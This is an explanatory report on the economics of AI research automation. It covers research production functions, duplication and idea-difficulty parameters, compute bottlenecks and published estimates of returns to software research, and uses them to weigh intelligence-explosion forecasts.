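# How AI labour substitutes for human researchers, and how to estimate its effect on research output

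## Research as a process with inputs and outputs

Research turns people's work, experiments and earlier findings into new knowledge. Economists describe it much as they describe a farm or a factory, by listing the inputs, measuring the output and writing a formula that connects the two. This approach has a new use now that AI systems do part of the work, especially at companies that develop AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026.

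The share of code that AI writes does not measure the rate of research progress, however. People who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and experiments stay scarce even when thinking becomes abundant. In AI research, the AI workers also run on the same computers as the experiments. Estimating how much AI labour speeds up research requires putting a number on each of these effects, which is easier with a common set of quantities.

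### Level, pace and inputs

Economists write A for the level of technology in a field, meaning the stock of knowledge researchers have built up so far, and dA/dt for research output, meaning how much researchers add to that stock per unit of time. Economists usually express output as a growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, and "the pace of progress" normally means this rate.

In AI research, A often stands for algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. The paper reports a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026 for models on a par with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. That is a change in the level of efficiency, and it implies an average pace of about 2.5-fold a year, or one doubling every nine months. Forecasts of AI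 labour's effect are hard to use unless they specify whether it changes the level or the pace. If AI labour doubled the pace, efficiency would double every four and a half months. If it instead doubled efficiency once and left the pace unchanged, the field would stay nine months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The inputs are labour, experiments and existing knowledge. Research labour, L, is all the thinking and coding that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiments in AI research are mostly trial training runs, and their quantity, E, is the computing capacity that a laboratory sets aside for them. Existing knowledge is A itself, and unlike the other inputs, it does not have to be divided among researchers. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) gives the example of a computer chip design, which ten factories can use as easily as one once engineers have invented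 it. Similarly, a laboratory that doubles its staff may need more computers, but all the new researchers can use the same existing knowledge.

### The law of motion

A law of motion is a formula for how a quantity changes over time. The usual starting point for models of AI progress is this one:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here R is research effort, the combined quantity of labour and experiments at a given moment. The constant δ only sets the units and cancels when we compare two situations, so the two exponents are the parameters that affect the comparison.

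The duplication parameter, λ, is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when parallel research effort rises by 1%. It is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Doubling the effort would double the pace if λ were 1, but if λ is 0.5, it multiplies the pace by only 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

Idea difficulty, β, measures how much harder further progress becomes as the technology level rises. It is above 0 because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an example that AI researchers have already used up, which is removing duplicated text from training data gathered on the web. Dividing the law of motion by A gives the growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β), so with constant effort every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^β. If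 β = 1 and a research staff of constant size raises A from 1 to 2 in the first year, it raises A to 3 in the second and to 4 in the third, and annual growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%.

Economists often write φ for the exponent 1−β, which Jones explains as the balance of two effects. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which he calls standing on shoulders. But each discovery can also make the next one harder, as each catch does in a pond stocked with 100 fish. If β is between 0 and 1, the first effect is stronger, and each researcher adds more than a predecessor did, but the percentage each one adds still falls. If β is above 1, the second effect is stronger, and each researcher adds less in absolute terms too.

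The law comes from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones (1995). In earlier growth models, including Paul Romer's, β was in effect zero. The growth rate in those models rises in proportion to the number of researchers, so a growing research workforce should bring ever faster growth. Jones found that this had not happened in the industrialised economies, and he modified Romer's model to fit. When β is above 0, steady growth requires a steadily growing research effort. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the rate at which effort grows. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, and estimates of it vary a good deal from field to field.

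If a laboratory doubles its research effort once and then lets it grow as before, progress speeds up at first, but the speed-up fades as the remaining ideas get harder to find. The laboratory permanently has more knowledge than it would otherwise have had, but the long-run growth rate of that knowledge returns to where it was. A lasting acceleration requires effort to keep growing at a faster rate, which is why people are interested in AI systems that improve the AI systems doing the research.

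### Bakers and ovens

Research effort, R, needs its own formula because a laboratory produces it from labour and experiments. Economists call a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs a production function. For a bakery, the inputs are bakers and ovens, and the output is loaves per day. The marginal product of a baker is the number of loaves per day that one more baker adds when the number of ovens stays the same. In a bakery with four ovens, a third baker probably adds a lot, but a tenth adds almost nothing because the ovens are already full.

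How quickly the marginal product falls depends on how well bakers can replace ovens. If each oven needs exactly one baker, an extra baker without an oven is idle. In practice, an extra baker can load the ovens more tightly, time the dough so that no oven stands empty, and prevent burnt batches, so labour can partly replace oven capacity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If bakers' wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of ovens, the cheapest way to bake the same bread uses σ% more ovens per baker. A σ of 0 means no substitution, 1 is the middle case, and values above 1 mean substitution is easy.

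AI research needs both labour and experiments, and it is not obvious how far more labour can make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out arguments on both sides. More labour can help because researchers with time to think design better experiments, choose among them more carefully and try ideas at small scale first. But someone eventually has to test an idea in a run that takes a lot of computing, and more thinking can't replace the result.

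The simplest formula is the Cobb-Douglas function, which corresponds to σ = 1:

R = E^γ · L^(1−γ)

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. One percent more experiments raises R by γ percent, and one percent more labour raises it by 1−γ percent, however much of either the laboratory already has. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, allows other values of σ:

R = [γ · E^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

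ρ carries the same information as σ in a form that suits the algebra. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and economists call the inputs complements: with E fixed, R approaches a ceiling however much labour the laboratory adds. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes and there is no ceiling. As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the CES function turns into Cobb-Douglas.

### How AI labour enters

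L includes both human and AI work, so a modeller has to decide how to combine the two. The choice depends on what the AI does.

AI can be a tool that helps human researchers get more done. Uplift is the ratio of what a researcher gets done with an AI assistant to what the same researcher would get done alone. If H human researchers have an uplift of 2 on everything they do, the labour input L is 2 × H. When AI is only a tool, there is no separate AI workforce to count, and no research happens without people.

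An AI system can also take over some tasks and leave the rest to people, in which case the human tasks tend to limit overall output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Models of task automation estimate how much L grows in this case.

AI can also replace the researcher altogether. L is then the number of human researchers, H, plus the number of researcher-equivalents that AI supplies. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that produces what one human researcher would produce in the same time on the same tasks. It may differ from an AI instance, which is one running copy of a model doing research work. If supplying one researcher-equivalent takes an amount c of inference compute, the computing that runs finished models, then L = H + (inference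 compute)/c. Whitfill and Wu use a sum of this kind for an imagined AI that substitutes perfectly for human AI researchers, where better algorithms let the same computers run more copies of the AI.

Work on whether AI progress could become explosive has usually assumed that AI fully replaces human researchers, partly because the modellers wanted to know what happens after AI matches them. Tadepalli points out that earlier papers derived their conditions for such an explosion by assuming complete automation. The assumption is also convenient because it reduces a whole AI workforce to one number that can be added to a human headcount. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, rely on this when they argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times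 as fast as that of humans, so total research effort grows much faster once the two are of similar size. Their argument requires AI labour that can meaningfully substitute for human research labour.

Adding AI labour to human labour implies that enough poor researchers equal one excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, make a related objection based on what coding agents do. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but only up to a certain height. An agent finds real improvements, including some that people had missed, until it has found all those within its reach. A second agent with the same abilities adds little,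 so two agents are worth less than two people even where one agent is worth one person. Cunningham and Shetty sort most existing models into those where AI speeds people up, often by automating some of their tasks, and those where it replaces them. They conclude that neither group describes the agents of early 2026 well.

Evidence from inside Anthropic also counts against describing AI labour in 2026 as a full replacement for human researchers. The company reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. It says "we are not there yet" on AI that designs its own successor. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast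 with help from AI*, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the company and its evaluator agree that AI does not fully replace researchers, which puts AI labour in 2026 somewhere between a tool and a worker who takes over some tasks.

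Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automatability, where AI can make the same improvements as human researchers at equal cost, from automation, where organisations have actually handed the work over to AI. Even after AI can do the whole job, regulation or slow adoption can keep people in their jobs for some time.

### A model laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 researchers and a total computing capacity, K, of 100 units. At the start it uses no AI labour and all its compute runs experiments, so L = 1,000 and E = 100. Because people and units of compute have no common scale, a CES function gives arbitrary results when applied to the raw figures. Measuring each input relative to its starting value avoids this problem, and L, E and R then all begin at 1.

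Let γ be 0.5, a value that keeps the arithmetic simple and has no evidence behind it. With experiments fixed at 100 units, research effort changes as follows when labour grows:

| Research labour | R at σ = 0.5 | R at σ = 1 | R at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |

The choice of σ hardly matters when labour doubles, but it matters a great deal when labour increases tenfold. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase already brings the laboratory's output close to its ceiling of 2. An estimate that has worked well for modest amounts of AI help can therefore be badly wrong for large amounts.

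Duplication reduces the gain further. Suppose AI tools give every researcher an uplift of 2, with σ = 1 and λ = 0.5. Labour rises to 2,000, research effort rises by a factor of 1.41, and the pace of progress rises by a factor of 1.41^0.5, or 1.19. Each researcher produces twice as much, but the laboratory as a whole moves only 19% faster. This report calls the laboratory's speed-up acceleration, to distinguish it from the uplift to each researcher.

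Now suppose the laboratory reaches the same 2,000 researcher-equivalents by full replacement, adding 1,000 of them as AI labour that uses c = 0.02 units of compute each. The AI labour takes up 20 of the laboratory's 100 units, which leaves 80 for experiments. Research effort then rises by a factor of 1.26 instead of 1.41, and the laboratory makes progress about 12% faster.

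## How much extra researchers add when nothing else changes

The simplest change to the model laboratory is to add researchers and hold everything else constant. The gain is less than proportional because of duplication (λ), which appears as soon as the new researchers start work, and idea difficulty (β), which increases as technology advances. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) also counts the difficulty of coordinating a large staff as part of λ.

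Scarce experiments also limit what extra staff can do, but the two effects are easier to see if we assume for now that research effort, R, rises in proportion to headcount.

### The gain at first and later

With λ = 0.75, doubling the staff multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.75, or 1.68, so output per head falls to 84% of its original level. Increasing the staff tenfold multiplies the pace by 10^0.75, or 5.6, and output per head falls to 56%. The next recruit adds less than the average because some of their work repeats that of colleagues. Under this formula, the recruit adds λ times the average, so one more researcher in the tenfold laboratory adds about 42% of what the average researcher produced at the original size.

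These multiples apply only immediately after the hiring. Suppose the laboratory's staff was already doubling every two years, and that λ and β are both 0.75, so that r is 1 and technology also doubles every two years. The laboratory then doubles its staff overnight and returns to its usual rate of hiring. The pace of progress jumps to 68% above its old trend, then falls to 45% above after one year, 32% after two years, 17% after four years and 5% after eight years.

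However, the laboratory keeps a two-year lead, ending up with twice the technology it would otherwise have had. For any λ and β, the lead equals the time the laboratory would have taken to double its staff through ordinary hiring. A forecaster who multiplied the old growth rate by 1.68 for ten years would put the laboratory's technology at about 11 times the old trend at the end of that period, whereas the law of motion gives 1.9 times.

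### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity as the growth rate in each field divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of that period as at the start. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 7% a year. They also found that research productivity fell for crop yields and medicine, and across samples of American firms. For the United States as a whole, they calculated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant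 rate.

These figures show that β is above 0, but not that returns to research are low. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. In the whole economy, research effort doubles in about 13 years. Growth of 2% a year raises income by about 29% in that time, which is 0.37 of a doubling, so r is about 0.37. Research productivity fell steeply in both cases, yet the implied values of r differ by a factor of more than ten.

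Part of that gap comes from the units. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip is different from doubling a nation's income, and as Tadepalli points out, the level of technology has no natural scale. For AI labour, the useful scale is how efficiently models run, because doubling that efficiency lets the same computers supply twice as many researcher-equivalents. An r estimated for chips or for the whole economy therefore can't be applied directly to AI research.

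### Estimates for software

The usual way to calculate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. This follows from the law of motion when technology grows at a constant rate. Technology's growth rate is δ · R^λ · A^(−β), which stays constant only if the rise in R^λ offsets the fall in A^(−β). This requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of technology, so λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of effort.

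Tadepalli's own estimate uses only two growth rates. In continuously compounded terms, AI efficiency grows by 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86 a year (about 2.4-fold). Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison across several fields of computing, and Tadepalli gives the range of its estimates as 1 to 4.

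The best data come from computer chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, a chess program whose strength ratings give a detailed record of its progress. Such records are rare in software research, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes. For most other fields, researchers have only an average rate of improvement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for language models and computer vision from such averages, using the number of published papers to measure research effort.

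| Field | Source | r | Interval | Efficiency gain per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | 1.8-fold |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | 2.4-fold |
| Language models, training | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | 3.7-fold |
| Mainly language models, running | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | 2.1-fold |

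Three of the four intervals include 1, the value above which AI research could sustain its own acceleration under the simplest assumptions. Estimates for other kinds of software narrow the range very little. *Estimating Idea Production* gives 90% intervals of 1.28 to 6.90 for SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, and 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming.

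Even the chess estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The statistical link between effort and progress is strong (p = 0.004), but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not correct for the possibility that programmers joined Stockfish because it was already improving quickly. They also found that dividing the growth rates overstates the return in chess, probably by a lot, which is a reason for caution about estimates in fields with little data beyond growth rates.

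For language models, the choice of effort measure affects the estimate about as much as the statistics do. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of today's language models that owes a lot to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured effort using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by 0.85 a year and spending on compute by 1.3, again continuously compounded. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, so research effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Training efficiency grew by 1.1 a year, which makes r about 0.96, roughly half the figure based on papers.

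The OpenAI measure leaves out academic research, which the company also draws on. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of effort and raise r. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such spillovers with a network of sectors, which a single field's r can't represent. In this network, research in one sector makes research in others more productive.

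The numerator is just as uncertain. Tadepalli pools four measures of efficiency growth, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The highest is based on the falling price of running models. The lowest comes from retraining older model designs and counts only improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on model size. Dividing each measure by the same growth in staff gives values of r from 0.1 to 1.4. The published central estimates of r for software mostly lie between about 0.8 and 2, but that agreement depends on similar choices about what to count.

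### Why λ and β are hard to tell apart

Even a perfect estimate of r would not determine the first step of a forecast, which is how much adding researchers immediately speeds up progress. For example, the ratio r is 1.2 both in a field with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.75 and in one with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25. If research effort grew at the same steady rate in both fields, technology would also grow at the same rate in both, and no amount of such data would distinguish them. But if both fields suddenly had ten times the staff, the pace of progress would rise 7.9-fold in the first and twofold in the second.

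Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this problem. In some earlier estimates, the exponent on research effort is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. They consider that unrealistic and conclude the data are too limited to estimate the individual exponents well, though they hope the ratio between them is more reliable. The λ in a forecast of AI's effect is therefore largely an assumption, including the 0.75 used above.

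A sudden change in staffing would help to separate λ from β. The immediate jump in the pace would reveal λ, because the level of technology would hardly have changed yet, and the later slowdown would reveal β. Laboratories seldom provide such a clean case, because they tend to buy computers when they hire people, and they hire most when they expect good results.

### From thousands of researchers to millions

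Using a constant λ also assumes that it holds for numbers of researchers that nobody has observed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year, which means it takes at least 14 years to double. Forecasts of AI labour apply the same exponent to increases of a thousandfold or more within a few years. Taken literally, the Jones model predicts that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress within five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that the model was written for slow growth across a whole economy and is probably a poor guide to such rapid increases.

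*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) develops this objection into an alternative model. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. They can't double it in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, implement and test improvements, usually over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at the same time. Trammell calls this parallelization technology, which is anything that lets researchers divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. In AI research, one example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents.

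In this model, effective research effort is limited by the scarcer of two things, the researchers and other inputs available or the technology for using them in parallel. If P is the amount of effort that current methods can use at once, a simple way to add the idea to the law of motion is:

dA/dt = δ · min(R, P)^λ · A^(1−β)

The ordinary formula applies while R is below P. Once R exceeds P, extra researchers add nothing until P rises. If the model laboratory can use 3,000 researcher-equivalents at once and has 10,000, the pace is 3^0.75, or 2.3, times its original level, compared with 5.6 times under the ordinary formula. Ho and Whitfill describe a smoother version, proposed earlier by Trammell, in which a CES function combines research effort with the current level of software quality. Because ρ is below 0, the two are complements, so a surge in effort can raise the pace only up to a limit,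 and the limit rises only as the software improves.

Trammell argues that a laboratory could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had, because just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Two practical limits apply long before a laboratory reaches that size. Many computations need the results of earlier ones, so some of the work has to be done in sequence. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other, learn from each other's results and divide themselves sensibly among projects.

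The forecast then depends on how fast P rises compared with research effort. If P keeps up, the ordinary forecast stands. If P rises faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than effort, progress can still accelerate without limit, but it takes longer. For instance, if P were already the limit and effort grew tenfold in a year while P grew only threefold, the pace of progress would rise 2.3-fold instead of 5.6-fold, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. If P rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

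This weakens the usual argument from historical data. Evidence that software has improved more slowly than research inputs would still count against runaway progress, but evidence that it has improved faster is no longer enough to show that progress would run away. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. If so, historical estimates of λ come from a period when R was below P, and they are of little use for locating the ceiling. Nobody has measured P for AI research, so the model gives a strong reason to doubt large extrapolations but doesn't provide an alternative estimate.

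Returns could also fall gradually, without a ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that research gets harder to run in parallel as the number of AI researchers grows. One way to express this is a logarithmic formula, in which each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the pace rather than multiplying it by a fixed factor, as a constant λ does. In the table, the logarithmic formula matches λ = 0.75 at the first doubling, and the last column assumes that P is ten times the original staff.

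| Size of staff | Pace with constant λ | Pace with logarithmic returns | Pace with a ceiling at tenfold staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 5.6 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 100 times | 32 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 times | 178 | 7.8 | 5.6 |

Data from a laboratory that had only doubled its staff would not show which of these formulas is right, but with a thousand times the staff, their predictions differ by a factor of more than 20. If returns are logarithmic, adding another 1% of staff at that size raises the pace of research by only about 0.13%, so λ has in effect dropped to 0.13.

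The choice of formula affects how soon, if ever, AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. If ideas don't get harder to find, a tenfold pace takes about 22 times the research effort with λ constant at 0.75, but about 9,400 times with logarithmic returns. If research effort doubled every three months, it would grow 22-fold in about 13 months and 9,400-fold in about 40. Logarithmic returns therefore delay a tenfold pace but don't rule it out. The fixed ceiling in the table does, because it limits the pace to 5.6 times the starting rate.

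### More workers or faster workers

All of these formulas treat extra labour as more workers working in parallel, but AI labour can also grow because each worker gets faster. Thinking twice as fast doesn't make a researcher duplicate anyone's work. If everyone in the laboratory worked ten times as fast, and experiments kept up, they would make a year's progress in about five weeks, ten times the old pace. Ten times as many researchers at the old speed would raise the pace only 5.6-fold at λ = 0.75.

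Researcher-equivalents combine the speed and number of AI workers, so the same count can have different effects on the pace of research. An AI workforce of 10,000 researcher-equivalents could be 10,000 instances at human speed or 1,000 instances at ten times human speed. Against a starting staff of 1,000 people, the 10,000 instances would multiply the pace by 5.6 and the 1,000 faster instances by up to 10. Uplift can also be miscounted this way. In the model laboratory, a twofold uplift counted as twice as many researchers, with λ applied to it, which understates the gain if the tools shorten each piece of work and no new lines of work begin.

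The time experiments take also limits the speed of research. If a project needs four training runs of a month each, and each run is designed from the results of the last, the runs take four months however many researchers there are. Faster thinking shortens only the gaps between runs, while faster chips or smaller tests can shorten the runs themselves. Ord finds that the same constraint governs explosive growth. In his analysis, the key quantity is the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to help produce the next. If the generation time is fixed, capability can't grow without limit in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

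### Whether AI copies duplicate more than people

Estimates based on human researchers might overstate or understate the λ of an AI workforce. Instances of the same model have the same training, so they tend to favour the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell regards this similarity among today's AI instances as a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. Similarly, in the comparison with apple-picking robots, a second robot with the same reach finds few apples that the first one missed.

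On the other hand, copies avoid some of the problems of a growing human staff. New instances can start with everything their predecessors knew, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off rise in the number of workers that a laboratory can use at once. A company also tends to hire the strongest candidates first, so part of the falling return to human staff may come from weaker later recruits, whereas all copies of a model are equally able.

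Which effect is larger could change over time. Developers can alter a model much more freely than anyone can alter a person's education, and Trammell expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Ten times as many copies would raise the pace 3.2-fold if λ for copies is 0.5, and 7.9-fold if it is 0.9.

Trammell proposes an experiment that could narrow the range. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Because every group starts from the same point, differences in their progress would mainly reflect duplication and coordination, and would depend much less on ideas getting harder to find. If each tenfold increase in agents multiplied progress by the same factor, a constant λ would describe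 the returns fairly well over those group sizes. If the factor shrank, logarithmic returns or a ceiling would fit better. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how easily a laboratory can raise that ceiling.

Other comparisons could identify the cause. If a group drawn from several different models beat an equally large and capable group of identical copies, similar training would be the likely cause. Comparing ten parallel agents with one agent given ten times as long as each of them would show how much the work depends on doing steps in order. The research problem would have to be large enough that the biggest groups didn't use up most of the available improvements before time ran out. Otherwise, idea difficulty would also affect the results and make λ look lower than it is.

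## How far scarce experiments limit extra researchers

Duplication and harder ideas would slow a growing laboratory even if it could run every experiment it wanted. In practice, its researchers also share a limited amount of computing, and if that amount stays the same while the staff grows, each researcher can run fewer experiments. How much this limits the laboratory's output depends mostly on whether research effort, R, has an upper limit that more labour cannot raise.

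### The ceiling on research effort

If experiments stay at their starting value of 1, the CES formula becomes:

R = [γ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −0.4, for example, a thousand times the labour makes L^ρ about 0.06. With unlimited labour the whole second term vanishes, which leaves the highest value R can reach:

maximum R = γ^(1/ρ)

If labour and experiments have equal weight (γ = 0.5), the ceiling is 5.7 for ρ = −0.4 and 32 for ρ = −0.2. There is no ceiling if ρ is zero or higher.

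| ρ | σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 1,000 times | R with 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

The weight on experiments, γ, affects the ceiling about as much as ρ does. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 20 if γ is 0.3 and 2.4 if γ is 0.7. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 for compute, the ceiling would be 2.7. Published ceilings mostly assume equal weights, so a reader who assumes different weights would need to recalculate them.

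### The case for a low ceiling

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a shortage of experiments would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. Of the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. That would be an odd coincidence if experiments didn't matter much. But Epoch AI concedes that the match doesn't show whether more labour could have produced the same progress.

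Epoch AI uses a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. This corresponds to ρ = −0.43 and, with equal weights, to a ceiling of 5.0. According to Epoch AI, a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold if its inputs complemented each other this strongly.

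Epoch AI doesn't show how it gets from 0.7 to "less than tenfold", but the law of motion gives a similar answer. Once R reaches its ceiling, nothing offsets the growing difficulty of ideas, so progress slows until it returns to its original pace. This happens when A^β has risen by the same factor as R^λ, which means A has risen by R's growth factor raised to the power r. Efficiency therefore improves fivefold before the acceleration ends if r is 1, and 25-fold if r is 2, which is near the top of the central estimates for software.

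History offers some evidence for a low ceiling. Programmers have automated much of their own work with software libraries and, more recently, language models, and scientists have bought labour-saving equipment for decades. Epoch AI observes that none of this set off an explosion in research. Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy with a growth model in which machines take over more and more tasks. In the model, output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the resulting acceleration, because the tasks that people still do, which they call weak links, limit total output. Their result concerns substitution among tasks, not between thinking and experiments, so it supports a low ceiling in AI research only by analogy.

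Epoch AI calls the evidence behind the factory figure low quality and accepts that σ in AI research could be 1 or higher. But it argues that a software-only explosion should be considered unlikely until there is better data.

### Whether factory data apply to AI research

Tom Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He rounds the manufacturing estimate to ρ = −0.4 and says economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. He applies the CES formula directly to the pace of progress, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. With λ = 0.75, a ceiling of 5.7 on research effort becomes a ceiling of 3.7 on the pace of progress, and a ceiling of 32 becomes 13.

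In some of his replies, Davidson questions how far the data apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas AI could raise research labour by several orders of magnitude. The factory data also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in how clever they are or how fast they think. Cleverness and speed of thought probably matter more in research than in a factory. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That is more than the formula gives at ρ = −0.4, even with unlimited labour, so either the researchers are wrong or the factory figure doesn't apply to research.

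Studies that follow firms for longer tend to find higher values of ρ, and Davidson borrows an explanation from Jones. If a bakery doubles its bakers overnight, some will stand idle, but over a few years it can switch to products that need more handwork and less oven time. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to make the equivalent change within days or weeks. This seems optimistic, because a laboratory would presumably need experiments to find out which new research methods worked.

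Davidson bases his own estimate of ρ mainly on how much he thinks unlimited, maximally capable researchers would speed up AI software progress. He finds a speed-up of less than ten times implausible, and one of less than 30 times somewhat implausible, and from this he derives a ρ between −0.2 and 0. These thresholds are his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, so they aren't independent evidence against someone who thinks the maximum is five times. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum.

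He also questions whether all progress depends on expensive experiments. Developers can also improve AI through better prompts, better software around a model, or model-generated data, and progress can continue as long as one of these methods keeps working. A CES function with ρ below 0 instead implies that research stalls if either input stops growing. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

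Davidson adds that the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference in the early stages. That holds for a tenfold increase in labour, but with a thousandfold increase, research effort is three times as high at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

### What the formula implies about the past

The CES formula implies that if labour without more compute soon hits a ceiling, so does compute without more labour. The history of AI provides something close to a test of this. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that research compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared, and 2025. Ryan Greenblatt has also used a figure of about eight orders of magnitude for compute, compared with three or perhaps four for research labour.

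Suppose that ρ was −0.4 with equal weights in 2012, and that labour has since grown a thousandfold. The formula then gives only 14% more research effort for a hundred-millionfold increase in compute than for a millionfold increase. Yet AI companies paid enormous sums for that last hundredfold of compute, which counts heavily against a strongly negative ρ, at least when E stands for raw computing capacity.

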